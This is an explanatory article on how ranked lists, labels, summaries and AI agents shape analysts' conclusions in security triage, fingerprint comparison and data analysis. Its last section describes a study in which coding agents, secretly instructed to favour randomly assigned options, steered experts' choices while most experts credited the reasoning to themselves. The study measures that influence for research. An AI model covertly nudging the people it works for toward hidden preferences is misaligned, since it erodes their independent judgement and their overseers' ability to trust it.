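# Human judgement in software-guided investigation: how suggested paths and presentation affect an analyst's conclusions

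## What is guided investigation software, and what is left for the operator to judge?

Guided investigation software proposes what an investigator should look at, test or do next. The simplest kind sorts a list so that the most likely items come first. At the other extreme, AI agents carry out a whole analysis and hand over the result. Most professionals use something in between, such as a security console that recommends how to classify an alert, a charting program that proposes another view of the data, or a search tool that picks out passages from transcripts of an AI system being tested. The operator is the person who uses the software and is responsible for the conclusion. Guidance means any help the software gives about the next step, whether a highlight, a ranked set of options or a single recommendation.

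People buy guided investigation software because they have more material than they can read. In computer security, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) cites an estimate that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved.

### One investigation, step by step

Suppose an employee's account signs in at night from a country she has never visited, and an hour later somebody creates a rule forwarding her mail to an outside address. The case goes to the company's security operations centre, the team that monitors its computers.

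The software first collects records of activity from laptops, mail servers and sign-in services. Detection rules and statistical models turn a small part of those records into alerts, and the software then groups alerts that share a user, a file or an address into one incident. This grouping determines what counts as a single case before anyone looks at it. If the sign-in and the mail rule had been in separate incidents, each would look more innocent. The operator's team chose beforehand which systems to monitor and which rules to switch on. On the night, she can only add a search of the raw records for something that no rule caught.

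Next the software ranks the incident against the others in the queue, and the operator decides how far down the queue to read. When she opens the incident, the software suggests actions, such as classifying it as a real attack and suspending the account. She can accept the suggestions, refuse them or look elsewhere, but it is hard for her to judge options the software didn't suggest.

The software also writes a summary. It selects which alerts to mention and how to word them, so it can describe the same record as "an unusual sign-in" or "a compromised account". The operator decides whether to read the underlying alerts.

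The operator still has to decide whether an attacker controls the account or the employee set up the forwarding herself for her holiday. The operator also judges how much evidence is enough to support that conclusion, which is recorded under her name. But the material she is judging has already been through four rounds of selection, and she had only a small part in most of them.

### Degrees of guidance

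Much of the vocabulary for guided investigation comes from visual analytics, a research field that combines automatic data analysis with interactive charts. In *Characterizing Guidance in Visual Analytics*, Ceneda, Gschwandtner and colleagues define guidance as a computer-assisted process that aims to close a knowledge gap, which is whatever the user still needs to know to continue the analysis. The user may not know what result to look for, or may know that but not how to reach it. The paper distinguishes three degrees of guidance along a continuous scale.

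Orienting is the lightest form of guidance. The software adds visual cues without recommending where to go next. The paper's examples include StratomeX, a tool for scientists who study cancer subtypes, which marks how subtypes in one dataset relate to those in another.

Directing software offers a ranking or preselection of alternatives, from which the user picks. Koop and colleagues built a tool of this kind for people who assemble visualisations out of processing steps. It compares a half-finished pipeline with a database of earlier ones and offers the most frequent completions. (Frequent is not the same as right, of course. The list favours whatever people did before.)

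With prescribing, the software chooses the steps and leads the user through them. Stack'n'Flip, by Streit and colleagues, shows a workflow as a stack of charts, with the current chart in the middle, the finished ones on one side and the remaining ones on the other. The analyst can leave the workflow, but the interface discourages doing so and shows the way back.

Ceneda and colleagues restrict guidance to helping users make sense of the data on their own, without taking over the reasoning. Later products have gone beyond this, as when a console proposes a conclusion by recommending "classify this as a false alarm". A wider definition that includes recommended conclusions fits current tools better.

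### When earlier answers change later suggestions

Adaptive guidance changes with the operator's earlier actions, such as accepting or rejecting suggestions. *Learning and Teaching in Co-Adaptive Guidance for Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Sperrle, Jeitler and colleagues, 2020) proposed the term co-adaptive guidance for cases where the user and the system both adjust to the data, the task and each other over time.

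*Lotse*, by Sperrle, Ceneda and El-Assady, presents a software library for building guidance into analysis tools. Its running example is a weather chart for someone choosing a holiday, in which each point is a city and a slider sets the month. One piece of guidance prompts the user to move on to the next month, following a rule simple enough to work through by hand.

It would be easy to take the threshold in this rule for a measure of confidence in the suggestion. It governs something else: the share of the current month's points that the user must have hovered over with the mouse before the prompt appears. If the user has hovered over *s* of *n* points, the prompt can appear once

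*s / n* > *t*

where the threshold *t* starts at 0.10. When the user accepts, the software multiplies *t* by 0.95. When the user rejects, it adds 0.05, up to a ceiling of 0.9. Acceptance therefore brings the next prompt earlier and rejection delays it.

Suppose every month contains 200 cities. The table follows three users through five responses. Each cell gives the threshold and, in brackets, the number of cities the user must have looked at in the current month when the next prompt appears.

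| Responses so far | Accepts every time | Rejects every time | Accept, accept, reject, accept, reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 (21) | 0.100 (21) | 0.100 (21) |
| 1 | 0.095 (20) | 0.150 (31) | 0.095 (20) |
| 2 | 0.090 (19) | 0.200 (41) | 0.090 (19) |
| 3 | 0.086 (18) | 0.250 (51) | 0.140 (29) |
| 4 | 0.081 (17) | 0.300 (61) | 0.133 (27) |
| 5 | 0.077 (16) | 0.350 (71) | 0.183 (37) |

If the first user answers each prompt as soon as it appears, by the fifth prompt she has looked at 95 of 1,000 cities, spread over five months. The second user is still in the first month and has looked at 61 of its 200 cities. Although they began with the same data and settings, they have learned quite different things about the weather.

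The two adjustments also differ greatly in size. From the starting value, one rejection raises the threshold by half, and it takes eight acceptances to undo it. Their order matters slightly. A rejection followed by four acceptances leaves the threshold at 0.122, while four acceptances followed by a rejection leave it at 0.131. The rule sets a maximum threshold but no minimum. Fourteen acceptances in a row bring the threshold below 0.05, so a user who always agrees gets the prompt to move on after looking at less and less.

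Whether that is good depends on why she agreed. The rule makes the same adjustment whether she clicked "accept" because she had seen enough of March or because she was tired of it.

This example is a demonstration, and its constants are not an industry standard. Sperrle and colleagues tested the library with two pairs of researchers who were building analysis tools. One pair, working on a tool for sheet music collections, used a cruder rule. Each rejection lowered a suggestion type's relevance score by 0.2, and the tool paused that type when its score fell below 0.5. The other pair left adaptation out. The trial examined how easily developers could build guidance, not whether the guidance helped analysts reach better conclusions. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found that the systems it covered used ad hoc techniques for guidance,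 so other tools may adapt differently or not at all.

### A deployed system: Microsoft's guided response

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a system that Microsoft launched in April 2024 inside Defender, its security product. For an incident such as the forwarded mail, the system can recommend a grade of true positive (a real attack), false positive (a false alarm) or benign positive (harmless activity worth knowing about). It can also list up to five similar past incidents and recommend containment actions, which in the 2024 version were containing a user account, isolating a machine or stopping a virtual machine.

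The grade comes from a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Microsoft retrained it every week on incidents that customers' own analysts had graded. The inputs included the organisation's identity, so that the model could learn the habits of a particular centre. The software shows the operator a grade only when the model's confidence is above a cut-off, which Microsoft set so that about nine in ten of the displayed grades would be correct.

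"Correct" here means that the model agreed with the analysts. This makes the system adaptive too, on a slower cycle than the holiday chart. A grade an analyst accepts on the software's advice looks like any other in the records, so it can help train the next model unless someone filters it out.

For the list of similar incidents, the software first makes a fingerprint of each incident from the set of detectors that fired. It then searches the same organisation's last 180 days in this order:

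1. incidents with the same fingerprint and the same recommended grade;
2. if those number fewer than five, incidents with the same fingerprint and a different grade;
3. if places remain, incidents that are merely close, by cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction), with a minimum of 0.9.

Exact matches rank above approximate ones, and ties go to the most recent.

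Freitas and Gharib designed the list for relevance, and it may serve that purpose well, but the first two steps make it a poor check on the software's grade. Suppose the same detectors have fired many times before, and the software graded some of those incidents as attacks and others as false alarms. If it grades the new incident as a false alarm, and five matching false alarms are on file, the list will contain only false alarms. An operator who opens it to check the grade will find five precedents that agree, but the software used that agreement to select them.

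According to Microsoft's documentation, opening an incident brings up a pane on the right with cards for triage, containment, investigation and remediation. Each card shows an action, the user or device it concerns and the reason for it, and the operator can apply the action from the card. A separate tab lists similar incidents. The software produces the cards as soon as the page opens, so the operator can see a recommendation before reading any alerts.

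People other than the operator also shape what the cards contain. In June 2025, Microsoft added recommendations based on live threat intelligence, and these changed which actions come first (Zeevi, 2025, *Introducing TITAN-Powered Recommendations in Security Copilot Guided Response*). An organisation can also upload its own procedures as guidebooks. According to Microsoft's *Customize incident responses for your organization*, uploading them requires a security administrator, and operators can review the guidebooks but not manage them.

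Microsoft publishes an application card describing the product's uses and limits. Under the heading "Not a substitute for human judgment", it tells analysts to treat the output as a starting point and to verify critical findings independently. In the same document, Microsoft recommends the automatic summaries, saying that they let analysts grasp an attack without going through each alert by hand. I don't think the two pieces of advice strictly conflict, since not every finding is critical.

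 But it falls to the operator to decide which findings are critical, and she decides with the summary already in front of her.

The published performance figures are for the 2024 version and are now out of date. At the confidence cut-off, the software offered a grade for 41% of incidents. Microsoft's security researchers judged 94% of a sample of similar-incident recommendations to be relevant. Freitas and Gharib counted confirmed and dismissed recommendations and found that users responded positively 89% of the time. This last figure measures how often users agreed with the software, so confirming a wrong recommendation also raises it.

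Microsoft has since automated some of the operator's work. Its documentation describes a triage agent that classifies supported alerts, closes those it finds to be false alarms and leaves those it judges to be real threats open for an analyst. In November 2026 the company made triage and investigation agents generally available under the name Perception. Security teams must still approve high-impact actions, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*. If the agent mistakes an attack for a false alarm, somebody has to search the closed alerts to find it.

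### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on earlier human factors research to describe two kinds of error that result. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when the operator closes the mail-forwarding case because the card recommended "false positive". An error of omission is missing something because the software did not flag it, as when she deals with one account but never finds the second, which triggered no alert. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes the problem to how people allocate attention. People skip their own checks most readily under heavy mental load, such as on a night shift with a full queue.

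Anchoring is staying too close to the first value or answer one saw. It can affect an operator even when she rejects the software's figure. For example, an operator who would have put the risk at 50 out of 100 on her own sees the software's score of 90, thinks it too high and writes down 80. Her estimate is still 30 points higher than it would have been had she not seen the score.

### Evidence, presentation and path

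Evidence is all the data available to the investigation, whether or not the operator has seen it. Presentation is the order, emphasis, wording, grouping and timing with which the software shows her evidence and options. The path is the sequence of items she examines and analytic choices she makes on the way to a conclusion.

If a new threat report identifies the outside mail address as a criminal's, the evidence has changed, and an operator who changes her mind has learned something. Moving an old alert to the top of the page changes only the presentation. The two holiday planners had the same evidence but took different paths through it, so each saw a part the other didn't. Presentation often influences conclusions by changing the path, since people tend to open what is in front of them. But two operators who read the same ten alerts in the same order can still reach different conclusions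 because one of them read a summary first.

The paper by Freitas and Gharib contains a good example of how presentation can affect a reader's conclusions. They report that the model rarely graded a real attack as harmless, at a rate of 2.4%. Their counts for one region show 220 such mistakes among 9,160 test incidents, which matches that rate, but only 1,149 of those incidents were real attacks, so the model graded 19% of the real attacks as harmless. (The counts appear to cover the whole test set, including doubtful cases on which the live system would have shown no grade.) The 2.4% figure is close to what an operator needs when looking at a single "harmless" grade, because about 2.7% of those grades were given to real attacks. Her manager needs the 19% figure to know how many attacks would be missed if everyone trusted the grades.

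## How can presentation change a conclusion when the evidence stays the same?

Like the manager choosing between the 2.4% and the 19%, an operator can reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. This happens in three ways.

Two operators may read the same items in a different order or with different words attached. Both have seen the same evidence, so if they disagree, it is because they weighed it differently.

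Or they may see different parts of the same data. The software ranks the items, the operator stops before the end of the list, and she never sees what was at the bottom. Nobody hid it from her, and she could have scrolled down. (Experiments on data exploration have tested how far guidance changes what analysts open.)

Finally, two analysts may reach different conclusions by analysing the same data differently. Suppose a security team wants to know whether a new tool has made it faster. Five incidents before the tool arrived took 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 minutes, and five similar incidents afterwards took 18, 19, 20, 21 and 62 minutes. The team got slower if the analyst compares means, which rose from 24 minutes to 28, but faster if the analyst compares medians (the middle values), which fell from 24 to 20. If the analyst drops the 62-minute incident as an outlier, the new mean is 19.5 minutes,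 so the team got faster by that measure too.

All of these choices are defensible. The mean suits a manager who has to staff the night shift, because the long incident took up staff time. The median describes a typical incident better. Dropping the 62 is reasonable if somebody left the case open while at lunch. But software that suggests removing outliers, or that shows medians by default, pushes the analyst towards concluding "faster". One trial tested this kind of influence by randomly assigning the preferences of the AI agents that professional analysts worked with.

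### Twelve items of evidence

The effect of stopping early is easy to calculate. Suppose the file on the forwarded mail contains twelve equally strong items. Six favour hypothesis A, that an attacker controls the account, and six favour hypothesis B, that the employee set up the forwarding herself. Each item that favours A multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, and each item that favours B divides them by 1.5. The operator starts with even odds, or odds of 1.

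After she has read *a* items for A and *b* items for B,

odds of A = 1.5^(*a* − *b*)

and the probability of A is the odds divided by one plus the odds. If she reads the whole file, *a* and *b* are both six, the odds are 1.5^0 = 1, and the probability is 50%.

Now suppose she stops after eight items.

- If the software put the A items first, she has read six for A and two for B. The odds are 1.5^4 = 5.06, and 5.06 / 6.06 = 0.835, or about 84%.
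- If the software put the B items first, she has read two for A and six for B. The odds are 1.5^−4 = 0.1975, and 0.1975 / 1.1975 = 0.1649, or about 16%.

The analyst has read eight of the twelve items in the file and weighed each one correctly. Her only mistake was to treat those eight as a fair sample of all twelve.

An ideal reader who finished the file would reach 50% in any order, because the order of a multiplication doesn't affect the product. This holds even when items overlap. If two alerts come from the same event, the one she reads second should change her estimate less, but the total change should be the same in either order. When people read everything and the order still changes their answer, they are weighing the items wrongly, as with anchoring.

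The one exception is that the order can itself be evidence if the software ranks items by information the operator can't see, such as a threat report. An ideal reader would then count an item's place at the top of the list as a thirteenth piece of evidence.

A reader who knows the ranking rule can also correct for it without finishing the file. Suppose she knows that there are twelve items and that the software lists every item favouring A before any favouring B. If the seventh item is the first to favour B, she can infer that the last five do too and reach the right answer, 50%, without reading them.

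The correction is only partial if she stops after six items, having seen only ones that favour A. She has learned only that at least six of the twelve items favour A. Suppose each item independently has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, which is one way to get a factor of 1.5. At least six items would then favour A 84.2% of the time if A were true, and 33.5% of the time if B were true. The ratio is about 2.5, which gives a probability of 72%, compared with the 92% she would get from simple multiplication (odds of 1.5^6 = 11.4).

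Real ranking rules are rarely this simple, and operators rarely know them. The rules can also change, as Microsoft's did in 2025, and with adaptive guidance they can change while the operator is working.

### Moving the true match in a fingerprint list

Fingerprint examiners routinely work with ranked lists. They start with a latent mark, which is a print, often partial, from a crime scene. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares the mark with a database and returns the most similar prints, typically ten or twenty, with the best match first. The examiner then decides whether any of them came from the same finger as the mark.

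Dror, Wertheim and colleagues moved the true match up and down such lists to see whether examiners would treat it differently (*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, 2012). The technical report behind the paper, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), describes the same experiment and two others.

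Twenty-three qualified examiners did the comparisons as part of their normal casework, without knowing they were in a study. The researchers took 160 marks of medium or low quality and made five lists for each. One list left out the true match, and the others had it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. Different examiners received different lists for the same mark. In total, the examiners went through 3,680 lists and made 55,200 comparisons.

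Their procedures required them to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, so the experiment tested only the effect of order.

The examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches, or 27.4%, by calling them either exclusions or inconclusive. The abstract of the published paper states that the position of the match affected these misses. The figures in the technical report are less clear-cut:

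| Position of the true match | Missed |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

Examiners did about as well with the match in last place as in first. If position had no effect, differences at least this large would appear about a third of the time (p = 0.336).

The claim in the abstract rests on comparison times. Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was at the top of the list, and across the whole experiment the quicker comparisons contained more misses. When Dror and Wertheim included both position and comparison time in one statistical model, position mattered among quick comparisons, but its effect faded among slower ones. The claim is plausible, but the researchers assigned only the positions. The examiners chose how long to spend, and prints they dismissed in seconds may differ in other ways from prints they studied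 for minutes. The two further experiments don't settle the question. Shuffling the list led to more misses in the first, but neither shuffling nor the position of the match had an overall effect on misses in the second.

Examiners rarely matched a mark to the wrong person's print. They made 49 of these false identifications, which clustered in the top two places on the lists. The researchers thought 37 might be clerical errors, because the examiner had reported more than one match in the same list, which she knew was impossible. The other 12 were also mostly near the top.

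But the software puts the prints that look most like the mark at the top, so these errors may have come from resemblance rather than rank. Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation because some of the false identifications happened in lists that also contained the true match lower down. They argue that if resemblance were the cause, such errors would appear only in lists without the true match. I don't find this convincing, because examiners judged each candidate separately, and a close lookalike in first place could fool someone whether or not the true match was further down the list.

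A better test is to shuffle the wrong candidates too, as the researchers did for some lists in their second experiment. The 31 false identifications in that experiment were again concentrated near the top, and in the ten-candidate lists they were more common when the order was shuffled. This suggests that a high rank itself has some influence. However, the researchers pooled shuffled and unshuffled lists when they analysed position, and only 16 of the false identifications came from ten-candidate lists.

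### Should the software shuffle the list?

One possible remedy is to hide the ranking by giving examiners the candidates in random order. Dror and Wertheim raise this idea but say it is "far from clear" whether it is warranted, because the ranking may help examiners more than it biases them. They consider it premature to recommend best practices from their study alone.

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes the Dutch National Police's fingerprint system, which already withholds names from the candidate list. The force was also considering removing the similarity scores and shuffling the candidates. The concern is that if 95% of hits are at rank 1, examiners will pay less attention to the rest of the list or skip it.

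The ranking is hard to give up because 95% of hits are at rank 1. If the other 5% were spread evenly over ranks 2 to 20, each of those ranks would hold the match in about one search in 380. An examiner who knew this would be right to expect little from candidate 15, and in a busy office she would save a lot of time by starting at the top. *Next Generation Identification system*, a paper on the FBI's fingerprint search, reports that a more accurate matching algorithm reduced the number of candidates compared per search. But an examiner who looked only at rank 1 would miss 50 matches in every 1,000 searches with a true match somewhere on the list.

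Letting the rank influence the decision itself creates a further problem, because the software computes the rank from the same ridges the examiner is about to compare. If she accepts a weaker resemblance at rank 1 because the software put it there, she is partly counting the same resemblance twice. Using the rank to decide where to look first is much easier to defend.

The best evidence on shuffling as a remedy is Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, which counts mildly against it. Shuffling raised the odds of missing the true match by nearly half. But the lists still showed scores, and the shuffle had attached them to the wrong prints, so the true match had an average score of about 1,500 instead of 2,900. This would have misled examiners who trusted the scores. The result provides little evidence about shuffled lists without scores.

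### When only the labels change

Labels can matter even when the list is short enough for everyone to see in full. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the public to compare a suspect's face from a surveillance camera with three candidates. All the candidates were lookalikes whom the researchers presumed innocent, and participants could answer "none of them".

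In one task, each candidate face had a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, which was presented as the software's but assigned at random. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the face labelled 98 as more similar to the suspect (4.21 on average) than the faces labelled 90 (3.58) or 84 (3.20). But the scores made almost no difference to whom they accused. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, 34.5% chose the face labelled 98, 31.8% the one labelled 90 and 33.6% the one labelled 84. The face labelled 98 always came first, so position may partly explain the difference in ratings.

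In the other task, the researchers randomly assigned a biographical detail to each face. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man said to have committed similar crimes before, 22.6% chose the man said to have served in the Coast Guard, and 26.2% chose the man said to have been in prison at the time of the crime. That last group may not have read closely, since only 21 of the 149 participants passed the attention check. The two tasks also used different faces, so comparing them can't show whether a biographical detail has more influence than a number.

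The confidence scores changed what participants thought of the faces without changing whom they chose. Dror and Wertheim similarly write that bias can shift how someone weighs the evidence without pushing the decision past its threshold. Suppose the operator in the mail-forwarding case suspends an account only when she is at least 80% sure of an attack. A summary that moves her from 50% to 69% doesn't change her decision, but the same summary would lead her to suspend the account if she had started at 75%. A study that records only final decisions can therefore miss an influence that would change the outcome of a closer case.

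### Guidance as a source of bias

In *Guidance in the human–machine analytics process*, Collins, Andrienko and colleagues (2018) list reducing bias among the goals of guidance, but warn that guidance can also introduce bias. Their paper is a conceptual review, so it gives reasons for concern but doesn't measure how often this harm occurs.

Software suggestions can reduce an analyst's bias or limit what she sees. An analyst who already suspects the employee will tend to look for incriminating evidence, and software can correct that by suggesting a view she wouldn't have chosen. But if she comes to rely on the suggestions, she may end up knowing only the parts of the data that the software suggested. Collins and colleagues are particularly concerned about "more like this" guidance, because it can keep an analyst stuck in her early conclusions and never show her anything new. With this guidance,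 an operator who happened to open an A item first in the twelve-item file would get another A item, and then another.

They also describe how software can affect the analysis before the analyst sees a chart. It may group the data into clusters, rescale an axis or remove outliers, and each of these can change how the chart looks. The analyst may see a pattern that isn't there if the software places items side by side because of a coincidental similarity, or miss an important detail if it merges items into larger groups. They suggest checking whether a pattern remains when the settings change, for instance whether a histogram keeps its shape when the bars get wider or narrower.

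They fear that over time analysts will develop what they call analytic atrophy, relying on suggestions so heavily that they stop thinking critically when it matters. They recommend that software suggest actions but never prescribe them, give the reason for each suggestion and its confidence level, and let the analyst dismiss it easily. This would rule out the prescribing degree of guidance in Ceneda and colleagues' scheme.

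Collins and colleagues also propose judging guidance by its coverage, which is roughly the share of relevant findings that an analyst could reach by following it. They admit that this is hard to measure, since nobody usually knows how many findings there are. Coverage also doesn't measure which side the missed items favour. The operators who reached 84% and 16% had the same coverage, since each had read eight of the twelve items, but the items they missed favoured different sides.

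### Is any presentation neutral?

A defender of guided software could reply that people without it also choose an order for the evidence. An investigator with a plain folder of files might open the newest first, go through them alphabetically, or start with whatever fits her hunch. Boley and Sun (2022), in *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty*, note that users of visual analytics usually have a lot of freedom to choose their own processing and charts, so their analytic choices vary without any prompting. Dror and Wertheim cite research in which people favoured the first option although the order was random. On this view, it makes no sense to call the software biased, because there was never an unbiased presentation to compare it with.

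The premise is right. Evidence has to reach people in some order and some form, and an investigator who follows her hunch can produce the A-first list without any help from software. But it doesn't follow that all presentations are equally good. Here are four ways to order the same twelve items for an operator who stops after eight and doesn't know the rule:

| Order of the items | Her probability for A after eight items |
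|---|---|
| A items first | 84% |
| B items first | 16% |
| Alternating | 50% |
| Shuffled | 50% in about 45% of shuffles; 69% or 31% in about 48%; 84% or 16% in about 6% |

Each of these orders has some influence on the analyst. The alternating order gives the right answer here, but the software could produce it only if each item had already been labelled with the side it favoured. Alternation could also mislead with a different file. If ten items favoured A and two favoured B, strict alternation would make the evidence look evenly balanced after the first four items.

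Shuffling often leaves her some way from 50%, but the error is as likely to favour B as A. The eight items she reads are a fair sample of the twelve, so the simple multiplication that misled her with the sorted lists is now a sound way to weigh them.

The reply also leaves out that a ranking rule affects everyone who relies on it, while one analyst's odd habits affect only her own cases. Suppose two colleagues work through the file without guidance and happen to start at opposite ends. One reaches 84% and the other 16%, so they can tell that something is wrong. If both had used the same A-first list, both would have reached 84%, and the second opinion would have looked like confirmation.

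A presentation should be compared with another presentation of the same evidence, with the same time to read it, rather than with an imagined analyst who sees everything at once and in no order. A ranked list may be biased and still be better than the order in which a tired person would open the files. To test this, researchers would have to assign the presentations at random, count both false positives and false negatives, and record the hours spent.

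The main fingerprint experiment made only part of this comparison. It showed how examiners treated a match at different positions on a ranked list, but not whether a police force should rank the list at all. Testing that would require giving half the examiners the usual ranking with its scores and the other half the same candidates shuffled and without scores. Gibb and Riemen were still calling for more research on shuffling candidates and removing scores in 2023.

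## Do professional analysts follow the path their AI agent favours?

An analyst who works with an AI agent hands over more of the job than a fingerprint examiner with a ranked list. The agent writes and runs the code and recommends methods, so it can influence every analytic choice. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this influence in a randomised trial. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the paper on 27 October 2026. The accompanying post, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

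Most research on over-reliance uses tasks with a known answer and measures how often people accept a wrong suggestion. Herdağdelen and colleagues instead gave participants choices between two options, either of which a competent analyst could defend. Agreeing with the agent was therefore never a mistake, so the trial measures the agent's influence rather than the participants' accuracy.

### The task and the coin flips

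Fifty people with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a treatment or programme, advised a fictional farm cooperative on whether to roll out its member advisory programme to everyone or discontinue it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), participants spent about an hour working on synthetic data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

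Each participant had to make four analytic choices and then the recommendation. For each of these five decisions, a separate coin flip set which option that participant's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make an honest case for that option, without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the data were clearly against it. The participants didn't know this, and KIberblick reports that none guessed.

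The researchers assigned the agents' preferences at random, so analysts whose agents favoured one option were similar on average to those whose agents favoured the other. If the two groups' choices differed by more than chance would explain, the agents' preferences caused the difference.

### Four choices, sixteen estimates

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces Anthropic's diagram of the options. Each of the four analytic choices can change the estimate:

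- **Outcome.** The analyst could measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. If the advisers persuade farmers to buy more fertiliser, the harvest can grow while each dollar spent produces less.
- **Comparison method.** Levels adjustment compares enrolled farms with other farms and corrects for recorded differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time. If the enrolled farms were already better for some unrecorded reason, levels adjustment credits the programme with their head start. Difference-in-differences removes a constant head start, but it goes wrong if the two groups would have drifted apart anyway.
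- **Coverage.** The estimate could describe the enrolled farms or the full membership. These differ if the farms that joined are the ones that gain most.
- **Weighting.** Every farm could count equally, or each could count in proportion to what it produces. Counting by production makes the result depend mainly on the big farms.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the cooperative has 200 small farms and 200 large ones, and each large farm produces four times as much as a small one. Eighty small farms and twenty large ones have enrolled in the programme, which raises yield per hectare by 6% on small farms and 2% on large ones. It would have the same effect on the farms that haven't enrolled.

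The average gain per enrolled farm is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2%. Weighting by production lowers this to 4.0%, because the eighty small farms together produce as much as the twenty large ones. In the full membership, half the farms are small, so the average gain per farm is 4.0%. Weighting by production lowers that to 2.8%, because the large farms grow four-fifths of the crop. Suppose also that enrolled farms had a head start of one percentage point that levels adjustment fails to remove, and that extra spending reduces the gain by two points when the analyst measures yield per unit of cost.

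| Estimated gain | Enrolled, per farm | Enrolled, by production | All members, per farm | All members, by production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield per hectare, levels adjustment | 6.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Yield per hectare, difference-in-differences | 5.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Yield per unit of cost, levels adjustment | 4.2% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Yield per unit of cost, difference-in-differences | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |

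Participants in the real trial had a threshold to compare their estimate with, a productivity gain of 3–4%, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. With a cut-off of 3.5%, eight of the sixteen invented estimates support rolling out, and seven of those eight use yield per hectare. An agent that persuaded the analyst to use one outcome measure or the other would have largely determined the recommendation, without mentioning the recommendation or saying anything false.

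### How often the analysts agreed with the agent

On the four analytic choices, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Obozrevatel gives the rate for each choice, including 92% for the outcome measure, which *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) also cites.

| Choice | Agreed with the agent | Implied effect of the agent's preference |
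|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | 90% | 80 points |
| Comparison method | 82% | 64 points |
| Coverage | 81% | 62 points |
| All four | 86% | 72 points |

The last column is needed because the 86% agreement rate includes decisions that the agent didn't change. Some analysts would have chosen yield per hectare whatever the agent favoured, and the coin matched their choice half the time. Suppose that in 28 of every 100 decisions the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and that in the other 72 she would have taken whichever option the agent favoured. The coin agrees with 14 of the 28, and 14 + 72 = 86. (This assumes that nobody picks an option just to defy the agent.) Herdağdelen and colleagues report the same 72 points as their main result, calculated as the difference between how often people chose an option when their agent favoured it and how often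 they chose it when their agent favoured the alternative. The figures for the individual choices are calculated from the agreement rates.

If the four choices in the analysis were independent, about 55% of analysts would have ended up with the agent's option on all of them, compared with 6% by chance.

KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent revealed its preference before the participant had taken a position. The researchers suspect that many participants had no view at that point. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

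Some participants stated a preference first, and the agent's coin flip then determined whether it agreed with them. According to Obozrevatel, they switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed. People sometimes change their minds for their own reasons, such as finding a problem in the data, so the 6% serves as a baseline. Subtracting it leaves a little over 50 points that the agent's opposition can explain, and the paper's own estimate is 53. If the agent spoke first in 77% of the 200 analytic decisions, the participant spoke first in only about 46. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but its exact size is uncertain with so few decisions.

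### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, participants accurately recalled most of the methods they had chosen, but their explanations were less informative about how they had come to choose them. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 15% in the paper's abstract includes everyone who mentioned the agent at all. Some press accounts describe them as people who admitted taking their arguments from the agent, but the share who did so could be lower than 15%.

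Neither figure shows that participants were hiding something or fooling themselves. A person who is asked why she used difference-in-differences will normally give a reason, and few would think to add who suggested the method. A standard method also has a limited number of standard arguments for it, so some participants would probably have used the same ones without an agent. The near-verbatim repetition is harder to explain that way. Which explanation is right makes little difference to a manager who reads the justification later. The reasons look like an expert's own, and she can't tell from them whether the expert ever considered the other option.

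Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 52% of those who answered the closing questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel adds that the agent had influenced this group's decisions about as much as those of participants who credited it with the leading role. KIberblick reports that people who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

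The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which estate agents showed a similar gap. Researchers gave them listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents anchored on those prices as heavily as students did but mostly denied it, while the students admitted it.

### Why the final recommendation moved less

The coin for the fifth decision had a much weaker effect. Among analysts whose agents favoured rolling out the programme, 54% recommended rolling it out, compared with 36% of those whose agents favoured discontinuing it. Both groups worked with an agent, so 36% is not a baseline for people who received no advice.

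Not all of the remaining analysts in each group recommended discontinuing the programme. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* mentions another answer, prolonging the programme, which the overall measure of the recommendation included. The published percentages are all consistent with 23 of the 50 analysts recommending rolling out, 15 discontinuing and 12 prolonging. These counts are a reconstruction, and the actual ones may differ.

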